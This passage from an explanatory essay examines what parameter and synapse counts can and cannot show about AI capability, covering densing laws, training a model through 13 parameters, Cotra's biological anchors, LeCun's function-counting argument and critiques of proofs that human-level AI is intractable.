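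Density can rise because developers train on more data, even if they haven't found a better way to use each parameter. Xiao and colleagues assume that the reference models train on 1 trillion tokens, but developers have trained many small models on far more. With its original constants, the scaling law above predicts the same loss for a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens as for one with 81 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. The smaller model's density would therefore be about 10 without any improvement in method. With the refitted constants, the equivalent model has 23 billion parameters, so the density would be about 3. Xiao and colleagues also note that the rate of growth depends on the choice of tests and reference models. Benjamin and Lawrence call the densing law paper "very suspect", though their post doesn't explain why.

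Whatever its exact rate, the trend does not extend to obscure facts. If density for these had also doubled every 3.5 months, accuracy in Li's test would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month for models of a given size, ten times the increase Li measured. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that relies more on reasoning, scores at a given size rose by about 2 points a month. Li's explanation is that better training can fit skills such as reasoning into fewer parameters, whereas an arbitrary fact always takes up about the same number of bits. Li says the result falsifies the densing law, but Benjamin and Lawrence point out that the law was never meant to cover factual recall.

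Other estimates compare models by the computation needed to train them. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, if a model takes 6 × 10^25 operations to train today, developers could train an equally capable one a year later with about 10^25. This rate is not directly comparable with the densing law, because training on more data makes a model denser but also takes more computation.

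In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss on a set of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A line fitted to the first three years would have badly underestimated the next year's fall. OpenAI doesn't disclose the sizes of these models, so readers can't tell from the losses alone how much of the acceleration came from larger models, more data or better methods.

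Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, helped make scaling laws famous with a 2020 paper. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) now attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to algorithmic progress. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with no more than 10^26 operations each, including some that were among the most capable in the world at the time. Outside estimates had usually been too high. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), this limit includes training after pretraining. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

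Kaplan also says that pretraining loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the loss doesn't measure the effect of the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. This stage can change a model's scores a lot while changing very few of its parameters.

### Training 13 parameters

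An extreme example comes from a group whose lead author also led the study of random text. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. They froze all of these and trained only 13 new ones. For each weight matrix W they changed, the update was

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the directions in which W has the strongest effect, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many weight matrices share.

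The task was GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote four solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems and got a reward for each correct final answer. In supervised training, it learned to imitate written solutions. The table gives the percentage of test problems the model solved after each kind of training.

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
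|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

At 16 bits each, 13 parameters take up 208 bits, enough to store the details of about four of Allen-Zhu and Li's fictional people. Training so few bits can't have taught the model English, arithmetic and how to solve word problems, so nearly everything it needed must already have been in the 7.6 billion frozen parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and reinforcement learning only had to change its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions.

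This is a sound use of counting, because the number of possible updates limits how much information training can add. It even gives a useful guarantee. There are 2^208 possible updates, and ln 2^208 is about 144. With the bound from the previous section, 7,500 examples and 95 percent confidence, the gap between accuracy on the training problems and on new ones is at most

√((144 + 3) / 15,000) ≈ 0.10

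or 10 percentage points. The billions of frozen parameters don't enter the calculation, provided that their values don't depend on the training problems.

Supervised training does worse with so few parameters, and Morris and colleagues think this is because the model has to absorb more information. It must learn to reproduce every word of a solution, including choices of wording that don't affect the answer. A reward contains at most one bit per attempt, and that bit indicates whether the answer was right.

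The gain from 76 to 91 percent may exaggerate how much the model's reasoning improved. In a second set of experiments, with a different prompt format and harder training problems, the same model scored 88.2 percent on GSM8K before training and 91.8 percent with 13 trained parameters. The harder tests are more informative. Training 13 parameters raised the average over six mathematics tests, including GSM8K, from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, while training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2 percent. Training 13 parameters therefore produced about two thirds of the improvement from full training.

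Within the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best score, as we would expect if they had learned more of the necessary skills in pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen may also have seen similar problems during pretraining, which would make the skills for solving them unusually easy to bring out. All the experiments were on mathematics, and Morris and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other fields, such as science or creative writing.

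## The argument that a network the size of the brain will match it

Language models store a roughly constant number of bits per parameter, so it is tempting to compare them with the one system everybody agrees has human-level intelligence. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another through connections called synapses. Learning changes the strength of a synapse, much as training changes a parameter. The comparison leads to a simple forecast:

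1. The brain has about 10^14 (100 trillion) synapses.
2. Each synapse does the work of some fixed number of parameters, perhaps one.
3. A system's ability depends on how many parameters it has.
4. AI will therefore reach human level when someone builds a network of the equivalent size.

Most published forecasts of this kind count operations instead of parameters, but they also start from the size of the brain.

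### From the retina to the training run

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, because its function is unusually well understood. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Moravec noted that robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. For memory, Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes.

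The estimate depends on whether we scale by volume, as Moravec did, or by number of neurons. The same paper gives 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain. Scaling by those counts would give a factor of 1,000 and an estimate 100 times lower. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that an earlier estimate based on neuron counts came to 10 trillion operations per second.

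Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, multiplied the brain's 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each and got 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. According to Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach this speed in 2023.

Moravec's hardware forecast was good. He predicted that cheap machines would have enough power in the 2020s, and by the middle of the decade a graphics card costing between $1,000 and $2,000 could do about 10^14 low-precision operations per second. (Kurzweil's forecast was too optimistic by a factor of roughly 100.) But the estimate of 10^14 covers only the computation needed to run a mind. The graphics card alone isn't enough for human-level AI, because someone still has to find the right settings for the network that runs on it. Moravec expected much larger computers to handle this training, and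 in *Rise of the Robots* he gave 2050 as the date by which machines would start to rival human intelligence.

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, added the cost of training. She estimated when a developer could afford to train a model that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. In an interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), she explains that she put the brain's speed at about 10^15 operations per second, then multiplied by ten, mainly because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones.

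The next steps, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* sets out, turn this speed into a training cost. Networks of a given speed have a typical number of parameters, and scaling laws estimate how many data points it takes to train that many. The last ingredient is the *horizon*, the length of time a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. That is about a second for predicting the next word, but ten minutes for a game of StarCraft. The cost is then

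training computation = operations per second × seconds per data point × data points

where a second is the time in which the model takes in as much as a person does in one second. For example, 10^16 operations per second, a horizon of 32 seconds and 3 × 10^14 data points give about 10^32 operations.

Cotra's estimate depends on the horizon as well as the number of parameters. A network with a horizon of 30 years can need a billion times as much compute to train as one with the same number of parameters and a horizon of a second. Cotra didn't know which horizon was right, so the report used three ranges for it. The report also included three other "biological anchors", or guesses from the brain's example about how much compute training would take.

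| Anchor | Median training cost (operations) | Weight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: what one brain computes by age 32 | 10^28 | 5 |
| Brain-sized network, horizon up to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15 |
| Brain-sized network, 1,000 to a million seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30 |
| Brain-sized network, a million to a billion seconds | 10^37 | 20 |
| Genome: as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10 |
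| Evolution: all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10 |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all of these estimates are far too low. The estimates all assume 2020 methods. Cotra then projected better algorithms, cheaper computing and higher spending. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022) reports that this gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

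### What a synapse is worth

Most estimates of the number of synapses in the brain fall between 10^14 and 10^15. The number also changes over a lifetime, and these changes don't support the argument. In 1979, Peter Huttenlocher found that synapses in part of the frontal cortex are about 50 percent denser at age one or two than in adults, even though adults are more capable.

How much a synapse stores is less certain. In 2015, Thomas Bartol and colleagues measured synapses from a rat's hippocampus and could distinguish about 26 sizes, which corresponds to 4.7 bits. This figure describes how many states a synapse can be in, so it is comparable to the 16 bits used to store a parameter rather than the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues found a parameter can hold. Nobody knows how much of the 4.7 bits a brain uses.

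Estimates of the brain's computation vary even more. Cotra assumes that a synapse does one to ten operations each time it fires, which happens about once a second. Joe Carlsmith, whose research Cotra relied on, gave a range for the whole brain of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. It is unclear how much computation happens inside neurons. Cotra leaves this out because synapses outnumber neurons about 1,000 to one, so the inside of a neuron would have to do as much computation as 1,000 synapses to matter. That may be plausible, since in 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network with five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single neuron from the cortex.

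### Elephants and whales

Ability does not follow from the number of neurons. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but it is not more intelligent.

The usual reply is that about 98 percent of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the part most involved in reasoning, has about 5.6 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in a person's. But the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than a person has by any common estimate. A defender can turn to synapses, or to neurons per kilogram of body, and may eventually find a count that puts humans first, but that count would predict nothing because it was chosen to fit the answer.

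Brain size surely matters to some extent, since a worm with 302 neurons couldn't learn chess however they were connected. But among large brains, how the neurons are connected and what the animal learns matter too, just as artificial networks with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in ability.

### Hinton's comparison

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize the standard method for calculating the slopes in gradient descent, suggested in interviews in 2023 that large language models may have a better learning algorithm than the brain, one that stores more knowledge in each connection. The largest models had at most about a trillion connections, or 1 percent of the brain's 100 trillion, yet Hinton said that GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person.

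A rough calculation supports the part about packing. In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that an adult retains about a billion bits. Spread over 10^14 synapses, that is 0.00001 bits per synapse, while Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits of usable facts per parameter. But Landauer's figure comes mainly from tests with material such as words and pictures, and many synapses are presumably used for other things, such as seeing and walking.

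People also know fewer facts than language models because they encounter far fewer words, so this difference in knowledge is weak evidence about the brain's learning algorithm. Hinton has long pointed out that we have about 10^14 synapses but live for only about 10^9 seconds, which leaves 100,000 synapses for every second of experience. A learner with so many connections and so little data needs to learn as much as possible from each example. A language model has far more data relative to its connections, so it needs to fit a lot of information into each connection. It is therefore plausible that language models have a "better" learning algorithm if "better" means fitting more facts into fewer connections, but the brain is still far more sample-efficient.

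Hinton's comparison also weakens the original forecast. If a connection in one system can hold thousands of times as much as a connection in another, reaching 10^14 connections has no special significance.

### The 20-watt objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, thinks that forecasting AI from biology is a mistake whatever numbers are used. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that chips and neurons use energy in very different ways. They also use computation in very different ways, and Yudkowsky argues that comparing their computation seems more sensible than comparing their energy only because we know less about the details. The computation needed to build an AI depends on how much its builders understand, which changes every year. Biology provides only one data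 point, and engineers aren't going to copy the brain's design.

One defence of the anchors is that they give a soft upper bound. Training a single enormous network is a brute-force method, so if it would work with some amount of computation, people will probably find a more efficient method before that much is available. Yudkowsky answered that we can't assume it would work. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would level off not far beyond GPT-3. He also conceded that this was hard to reconcile with his other complaint, that Cotra's dates were predictably too late. If the brute-force method might fail with any amount of computation, an estimate of how much it needs can't show that the dates are too late. He concluded that we can learn very little from the biological estimate, and said that he separately expected AI sooner.

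The suspicion about levelling off now looks wrong. Nobody has trained the exact 2020 design at brain scale, but OpenAI's pretraining losses kept falling and have recently fallen faster. The objection about resources doesn't depend on that suspicion, and I can't find a good reply to the objection in the defences of the anchors.

 Their main argument is that the alternatives are worse.

Cotra told Filan that people who extrapolate from how impressive AI seems can get anything from a couple of years to 1,000, depending on whether they count jobs automated or animals matched. Anchors replace impressiveness with something measurable, and Cotra's range using them was about 10 to 80 years. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, in an article also called *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), considered the method less trustworthy than a model of how COVID-19 spreads but still the best available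 source of a best guess. It is reasonable to defend a wide range this way, but the argument gives much weaker support to the year in the middle.

### How the forecasts fared

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) compares the inputs to Cotra's model with what happened. Cotra's report predicted spending and the price of computing well, but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year, when the later estimate was 200 percent. Cotra had taken the rate mainly from one study of image classifiers and then lowered it, while warning that this was the least researched part of the model. Alexander says that effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. When John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model, its estimate for human-level AI moved from 2043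 to 2030.

We can roughly reproduce this shift without any neuroscience. Alexander puts GPT-3 about 12 orders of magnitude from the goal. Starting from 2020, closing that gap takes about 22 years if growth is 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years if it is 10.7-fold. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's speed moves the date by about two years at the slower rate and one at the faster. So if the brain is a sensible target, the date depends heavily on growth rates that have nothing to do with the brain.

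*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues against relying on an average of Cotra's anchors, because averaging guesses cancels out their errors only if the process that produces them is sound. One of the anchors consisted mostly of computation by nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems have no obvious bearing on the cost of training an AI. Alexander anticipates this objection and replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and that removing them barely changes the result, but admits that this may have been luck.

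In December 2025, Yudkowsky had already complained in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy had centred its expectations on what he considered a bad estimate by Cotra. In the discussion of his post, one participant pointed out that Cotra's report had predicted billion-dollar training runs by 2025. In 2022, forecasters with strong track records had expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million, and even the largest of 2050 to cost only $300 million.

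The anchors look high for much of what AI can already do, though it is too early to call the 2052 date wrong, since the world economy isn't yet growing ten times as fast. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that put algorithmic progress at around three- to fourfold a year. At threefold, the 10^26 operations that were enough for most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models are equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 with 2020 methods, less than a thousandth of Cotra's lowest estimate for a brain-sized network. Yet the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

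### Networks smaller than a brain

Some people use the same comparison to reassure themselves that AI can't be anywhere near human level. The largest open model in Li's test of obscure facts has 1.6 trillion parameters, less than 2 percent of the brain's 100 trillion synapses.

Ruling out smaller networks requires an even stronger premise than forecasting that a network the size of the brain will match it. We would have to know that no design can do the same work with fewer connections. The brain shows that 10^14 synapses can be enough for human intelligence, but not that they are necessary.

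There are good reasons to think that some networks could match the brain with fewer parameters than it has synapses. A convolutional network can reuse its weights across an image, whereas a brain needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field. A language model that writes out its reasoning also reuses its parameters for every token. Chips are faster too. Yudkowsky notes that a typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, while a chip can do a billion steps one after another in that time. A fast serial machine can imitate many slow parts working in parallel, which in general can't imitate a long series of steps.

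A smaller network can store fewer arbitrary facts. At 2 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters hold about 250 gigabytes, and no training method will make them hold 100 terabytes of random data. But this limits an AI's ability only if the task requires more memorized information than the network can hold. Landauer estimated that people retain about an eighth of a gigabyte, and an AI can also look up facts it hasn't memorized.

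The brain comparison can still help anyone planning a network of a given size make a rough estimate of the storage, data and computation it would need. Storing 10^14 parameters at 16 bits each takes 200 terabytes. Training them on 20 tokens per parameter would require 2 × 10^15 tokens, over 100 times the 15 trillion that developers have used for some 8-billion-parameter models. It would also take about 10^30 operations, or 10,000 times Anthropic's 10^26. These figures don't show when such a network will be built, which depends on prices and budgets, or how capable it will be, which depends on the design, the data and the training.

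## Arguments that limited capacity rules out human-level AI

Some people who doubt that AI can match humans compare parameters with synapses. Others argue that there are too many possible functions for any mind to be general, that there are too many possible situations for a machine to learn how people behave in them, or that a language model has too few layers for long reasoning. These last three arguments start from correct calculations or theorems, and the dispute is over whether those results imply a limit on AI.

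### One million nerve fibres

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, argued from the number of possible functions in a 2019 interview, the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres connect each eye to the brain. LeCun treats each fibre as either on or off, so the signal from one eye is a string of a million bits, and recognizing a pattern means computing a yes-or-no function of those bits. There are 2^1,000,000 possible signals and 2^(2^1,000,000) such functions. (In the interview, LeCun mistakenly gave the first number as the number of functions.)

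In December 2025, during a public argument with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, LeCun added an estimate for the brain. If the brain has 10^14 synapses and each takes 32 bits to describe, the total is 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so it can represent at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) functions. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible functions, and the exponent in that number, 2^1,000,000, is about 10^301,030. LeCun concludes that people can compute only a vanishingly small share of the possible functions. On this view, human intelligence is highly specialized, and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is a bad name for AI that matches it.

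The count is sound. The same reasoning shows that a network with P parameters of b bits each can represent at most 2^(bP) functions. The rough inputs don't affect the conclusion. Recording which neuron each synapse comes from would take about 37 more bits per synapse, roughly doubling the brain's exponent. Even a million bits per synapse would raise the exponent only to 10^20.

The count applies to every finite learner. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters can't represent every yes-or-no function of 44 binary inputs. By LeCun's estimate, the brain can't represent every such function of 52 inputs, and a computer that stored one bit in each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe couldn't do so for 266. The argument rules out a universal intelligence that could compute any function of what it sees. It can't show that AI will be less capable than people, because people have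 the same limitation.

The share of functions that a system can represent is also a strange measure of how general it is. The small network in the running example can represent almost all functions of its seven inputs, so by this measure it is far more general than a person. By the same measure, a person would become more general by closing one eye, because the second eye's million fibres square the number of possible signals and so reduce the share of functions the person can represent.

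LeCun argues that we feel general, and can't think of any important function the brain is missing, because we can't imagine tasks outside our comprehension. His example is a gas. We track its pressure, volume and temperature, and treat the motions of its individual molecules as heat, but those motions might have a strong structure that we aren't wired to perceive.

The count doesn't support that claim, though it may be true. There are fewer than 2^(10^15) functions with a description shorter than 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes, and a limit of 2^(3.2 × 10^15) functions leaves room for all of them. So the count alone doesn't rule out any function that someone could describe in under 125 terabytes, whether or not people would see the point of it. Nearly all the functions it does rule out have no shorter description in any language, so they would look like noise to any observer.

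LeCun's other example in the interview is more informative. Suppose someone cuts a baby's optic nerve and inserts a device that connects the fibres to the brain in a random but fixed order. All the information still reaches the brain. LeCun expects the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual cortex mainly connects neighbouring points, and signals from neighbouring points in the world would now arrive far apart.

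LeCun's thought experiment is about learning, not about how many functions the brain can represent. A fully connected network would learn as well from scrambled images as from normal ones, since it starts with no information about which pixels are neighbours. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, fully connected networks were much worse than convolutional ones at classifying new photographs. The specialization LeCun describes is real, and vision depends heavily on it.

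### General and universal

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun had started the argument with Hassabis by dismissing the idea of general intelligence on another podcast. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize somewhat in the kind of data it learns from, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. But he argued that a general system's architecture can, in theory, learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and large AI models both qualify because both are approximately Turing machines.

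LeCun and three colleagues responded in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments, and take Hassabis's "general intelligence" to mean instead the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They argue that people have neither. They doubt that the brain is even approximately Turing-complete, and say it would make little difference if it were, because people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

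People who make these arguments are right that Turing-completeness doesn't establish much. Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule, is Turing-complete too, and it isn't intelligent. We also can't infer much about what a system can learn in a lifetime from what it could learn with unlimited time. A learner with unlimited time could break a cipher by trying every key, but a 256-bit key could take about 10^77 tries.

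However, Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from counting functions, saying that we can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of them. This adds nothing to their point about limited time and memory, because a learner that can represent only a tiny fraction of all functions might still be able to learn every function anyone needs.

Both sides also appeal to chess. LeCun says that people are terrible at it because they don't have enough memory to search through many sequences of moves. Goldfeder and colleagues add that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best player in history, is good only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that plays much better. Hassabis finds it more remarkable that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Both observations are true, because a system can be far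 from the best possible at any one task and still be able to learn a very wide range of them. Whether to call such a system "general" depends mostly on how the word is defined.

Goldfeder and colleagues don't treat the count as a ceiling on AI. They propose a goal beyond human ability, *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. Such a system could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure progress by how quickly the system learns new skills. LeCun does call predictions of AGI within a year or two delusional, but that's because he thinks the real world is too complicated for language models to capture by turning it into tokens.

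The same paper also uses limited capacity to argue against building one system for everything. If a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero, so a specialist should do better at its own task. The paper gives the example of an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry, which it argues is unlikely to beat a specialist at either.

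Dividing a network's capacity among tasks makes sense only if the tasks have nothing in common. A model that learns to read can use that skill in law, medicine and history without learning it separately for each. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, and can hurt when they compete for the same capacity. We can't tell from the number of tasks which effect is larger. Even if a specialist always beats a generalist of the same size, the generalist could still outperform people, who also have to divide their limited capacity among many tasks.

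### Learning human behaviour from examples

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they have proved that creating human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, so any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". To illustrate the difficulty, they estimate that a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations. Gyges criticizes this figure in particular.

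A large number of situations doesn't make learning hard. A threshold unit with 900 yes/no inputs has about 8 × 10^270 possible inputs, more than the conversation has. But its VC dimension is only 901, so on the order of 9,000 examples are enough to get its error down to 10 percent, and a fast method can find weights that fit them. The learner doesn't need to see every situation, because one rule covers them all. Gyges makes a similar point about phone autocorrect, which does better than chance without checking every possible option.

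The proof itself doesn't rely on this number. Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw samples from a distribution D of situations paired with human behaviours. Each situation s is a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains the ones that a person might show in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

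Pr(A(s) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

where |B_s| / |B| is the success rate of random guessing and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat it. The margin can shrink as situations get longer, as long as it stays above 1/n^d for some fixed d. With n = 900 and d = 1, it would be only about 0.1 percentage points. Ingenia's method doesn't even have to work every time, since a similarly small chance of finding such a program is enough.

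The engineer has other advantages too. The data contain no errors, a suitable program always exists, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that, even so, no method can solve this problem in polynomial time.

They do this by linking it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The input is a source of random n-bit strings with yes/no labels, together with a promise that either a small, efficient program gets every label right or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. The problem is to tell which is true.

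Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run the method several times and test the resulting programs on new samples. If the best program clearly beat guessing, a perfect program would have to exist, and if no program did, we could conclude with high confidence that no perfect program exists. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so Ingenia can't have a fast method. Like most such results, the proof relies on the unproven but widely believed assumption that NP-complete problems have no fast solution, even for methods that use randomness.

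### What the proof leaves out

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof has a gap because the meaning of D changes. When van Rooij and colleagues describe the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. The labels in Perfect-vs-Chance therefore don't have to be related to people. A method that learns human behaviour could fail on those labels, and then it wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction.

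The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every such distribution. This is correct, but computer scientists have known in broad terms since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are infeasible to learn. The theorem does not show whether human behaviour is among them.

Guerzhoy shows that if the proof supported the conclusion, it would also rule out learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, which networks have been doing since 2012. Every step of the proof stays the same when ImageNet's categories replace human behaviour. By the same reasoning, it would be intractable to learn whether an image's average brightness is above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, a rule that takes one line of code. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because the general problem is NP-complete. A fast method exists if, for example, every condition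 in the puzzle involves at most two variables.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their result is a lower limit on the real difficulty, because real engineers have worse data and need to do much better than chance. Guerzhoy replies that they made the problem easier in some ways but harder in another, by requiring the method to work for any distribution. If so, their result doesn't give a lower limit.

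Repairing the proof would require defining human-like behaviour mathematically and then arguing that it is hard to learn. Such behaviour clearly has a lot of structure. For instance, people playing chess follow the rules, and the images people see are far from random pixels.

A defender could reply that people can carry out any algorithm, including ciphers, so some of their behaviour is impossible to learn from inputs and outputs. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, because their working memory is limited. They would often need pen and paper. If the training data include what they write down, learning may become much easier, as it did when researchers gave networks the intermediate results of a hidden parity. If the data leave it out, the problem may be impossible but artificial, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret random key. Another person couldn't predict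 those messages either, so failing to predict them wouldn't put an AI below human level.

Van Rooij and colleagues also draw practical conclusions that would not follow even from a repaired proof. They write that AI systems will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". But a system that is wrong in 1 percent of 10^270 equally likely situations is wrong in 10^268 of them and still right 99 percent of the time. Intractability also describes how the required time grows with the size of the input, not how much time a conversation of a particular length requires. Programs regularly solve NP-complete problems with many thousands of variables when the problems have helpful structure.

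They extend their conclusion to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, and argue that nobody could build a mind piece by piece either. If building the pieces and combining them were both feasible, building the whole would be too, which would contradict the theorem. The inference is valid, but it has the same gap, because the theorem doesn't show that building the whole is infeasible.

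Some of their other claims don't depend on the theorem. They say that AI systems which seem human-like often behave differently from people in more rigorous tests, which researchers can check for each system. They also object to claims that AGI is inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved it is.

Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original paper. Van Rooij and colleagues don't appear to have published a response.

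A second paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), argues from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced beings with human-level language. If no physical process can do that in a feasible time, then either NP-complete problems have fast solutions or humanity is the result of an exponentially unlikely event. This is a good reason to doubt that producing human-level intelligence is always infeasible, but it is weak evidence about machine learning, because evolution took billions of years and didn't work by learning from samples of human behaviour.

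### Long calculations in a fixed number of layers

In a second paper, Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they would establish, and finds that a surprising number are about learnability. For example, LeCun argues that language models lack a *world model*, an internal model of how the world works. A large enough network could in principle represent one, so the question is whether training on text produces it. By contrast, Guerzhoy interprets the phrase "stochastic parrots" as a claim about what language models can represent, because it likens them to n-gram models, which predict the next word from a fixed number of previous words and can't add two numbers of arbitrary length.

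Transformers have a representational limit because each token passes through a fixed number of layers, while some calculations seem to need more sequential steps as the input grows. If human-level thinking includes such calculations, it might seem out of reach for any transformer.

The limit applies to one pass through the network and to inputs of unlimited length, so it rules out less than it first seems to. In the cup problem, a network can combine the first rearrangement with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, then combine the results in pairs, instead of processing the rearrangements one at a time. This takes 10 rounds for about 1,000 rearrangements and 20 for about a million. If each round took three layers, a network with GPT-3's 96 layers could complete 32 rounds, enough for about four billion rearrangements. Training might not find weights that do this, however.

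Other calculations don't seem to allow this shortcut. One example is to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed large number, and repeat this a million times. If that divisor is the product of two secret primes, no known method is much faster than doing the squarings in order. There is therefore no known way for a transformer with 96 layers to get the answer in one pass.

A person couldn't do this calculation mentally either. Quick human judgements also involve few steps in sequence. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a half-second judgement allows only about 100 firings in a row, close to the number of layers in GPT-3. For longer problems, people think for longer and write things down, so comparing a person who has a notebook with a model that has none measures the effect of the notebook as well as the difference between their brains.

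A model can write down intermediate steps, as a person would in a notebook. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning, a model with 96 layers can apply up to 960,000 layers in sequence, which is why written steps add so much in Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems. Tools leave the model with even less to compute. For the repeated squaring, a model with access to an ordinary computer only has to write a few lines of code, which the computer can run in seconds.

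Goldfeder and colleagues have a different objection to long written reasoning. Language models produce one token at a time, and errors can accumulate. If each of n steps is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance of getting them all right is

(1 − e)^n

If a model makes an error on 1 percent of steps, it completes a 1,000-step calculation correctly only about once in 23,000 attempts. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore call long tasks "brittle" for such models and recommend other designs.

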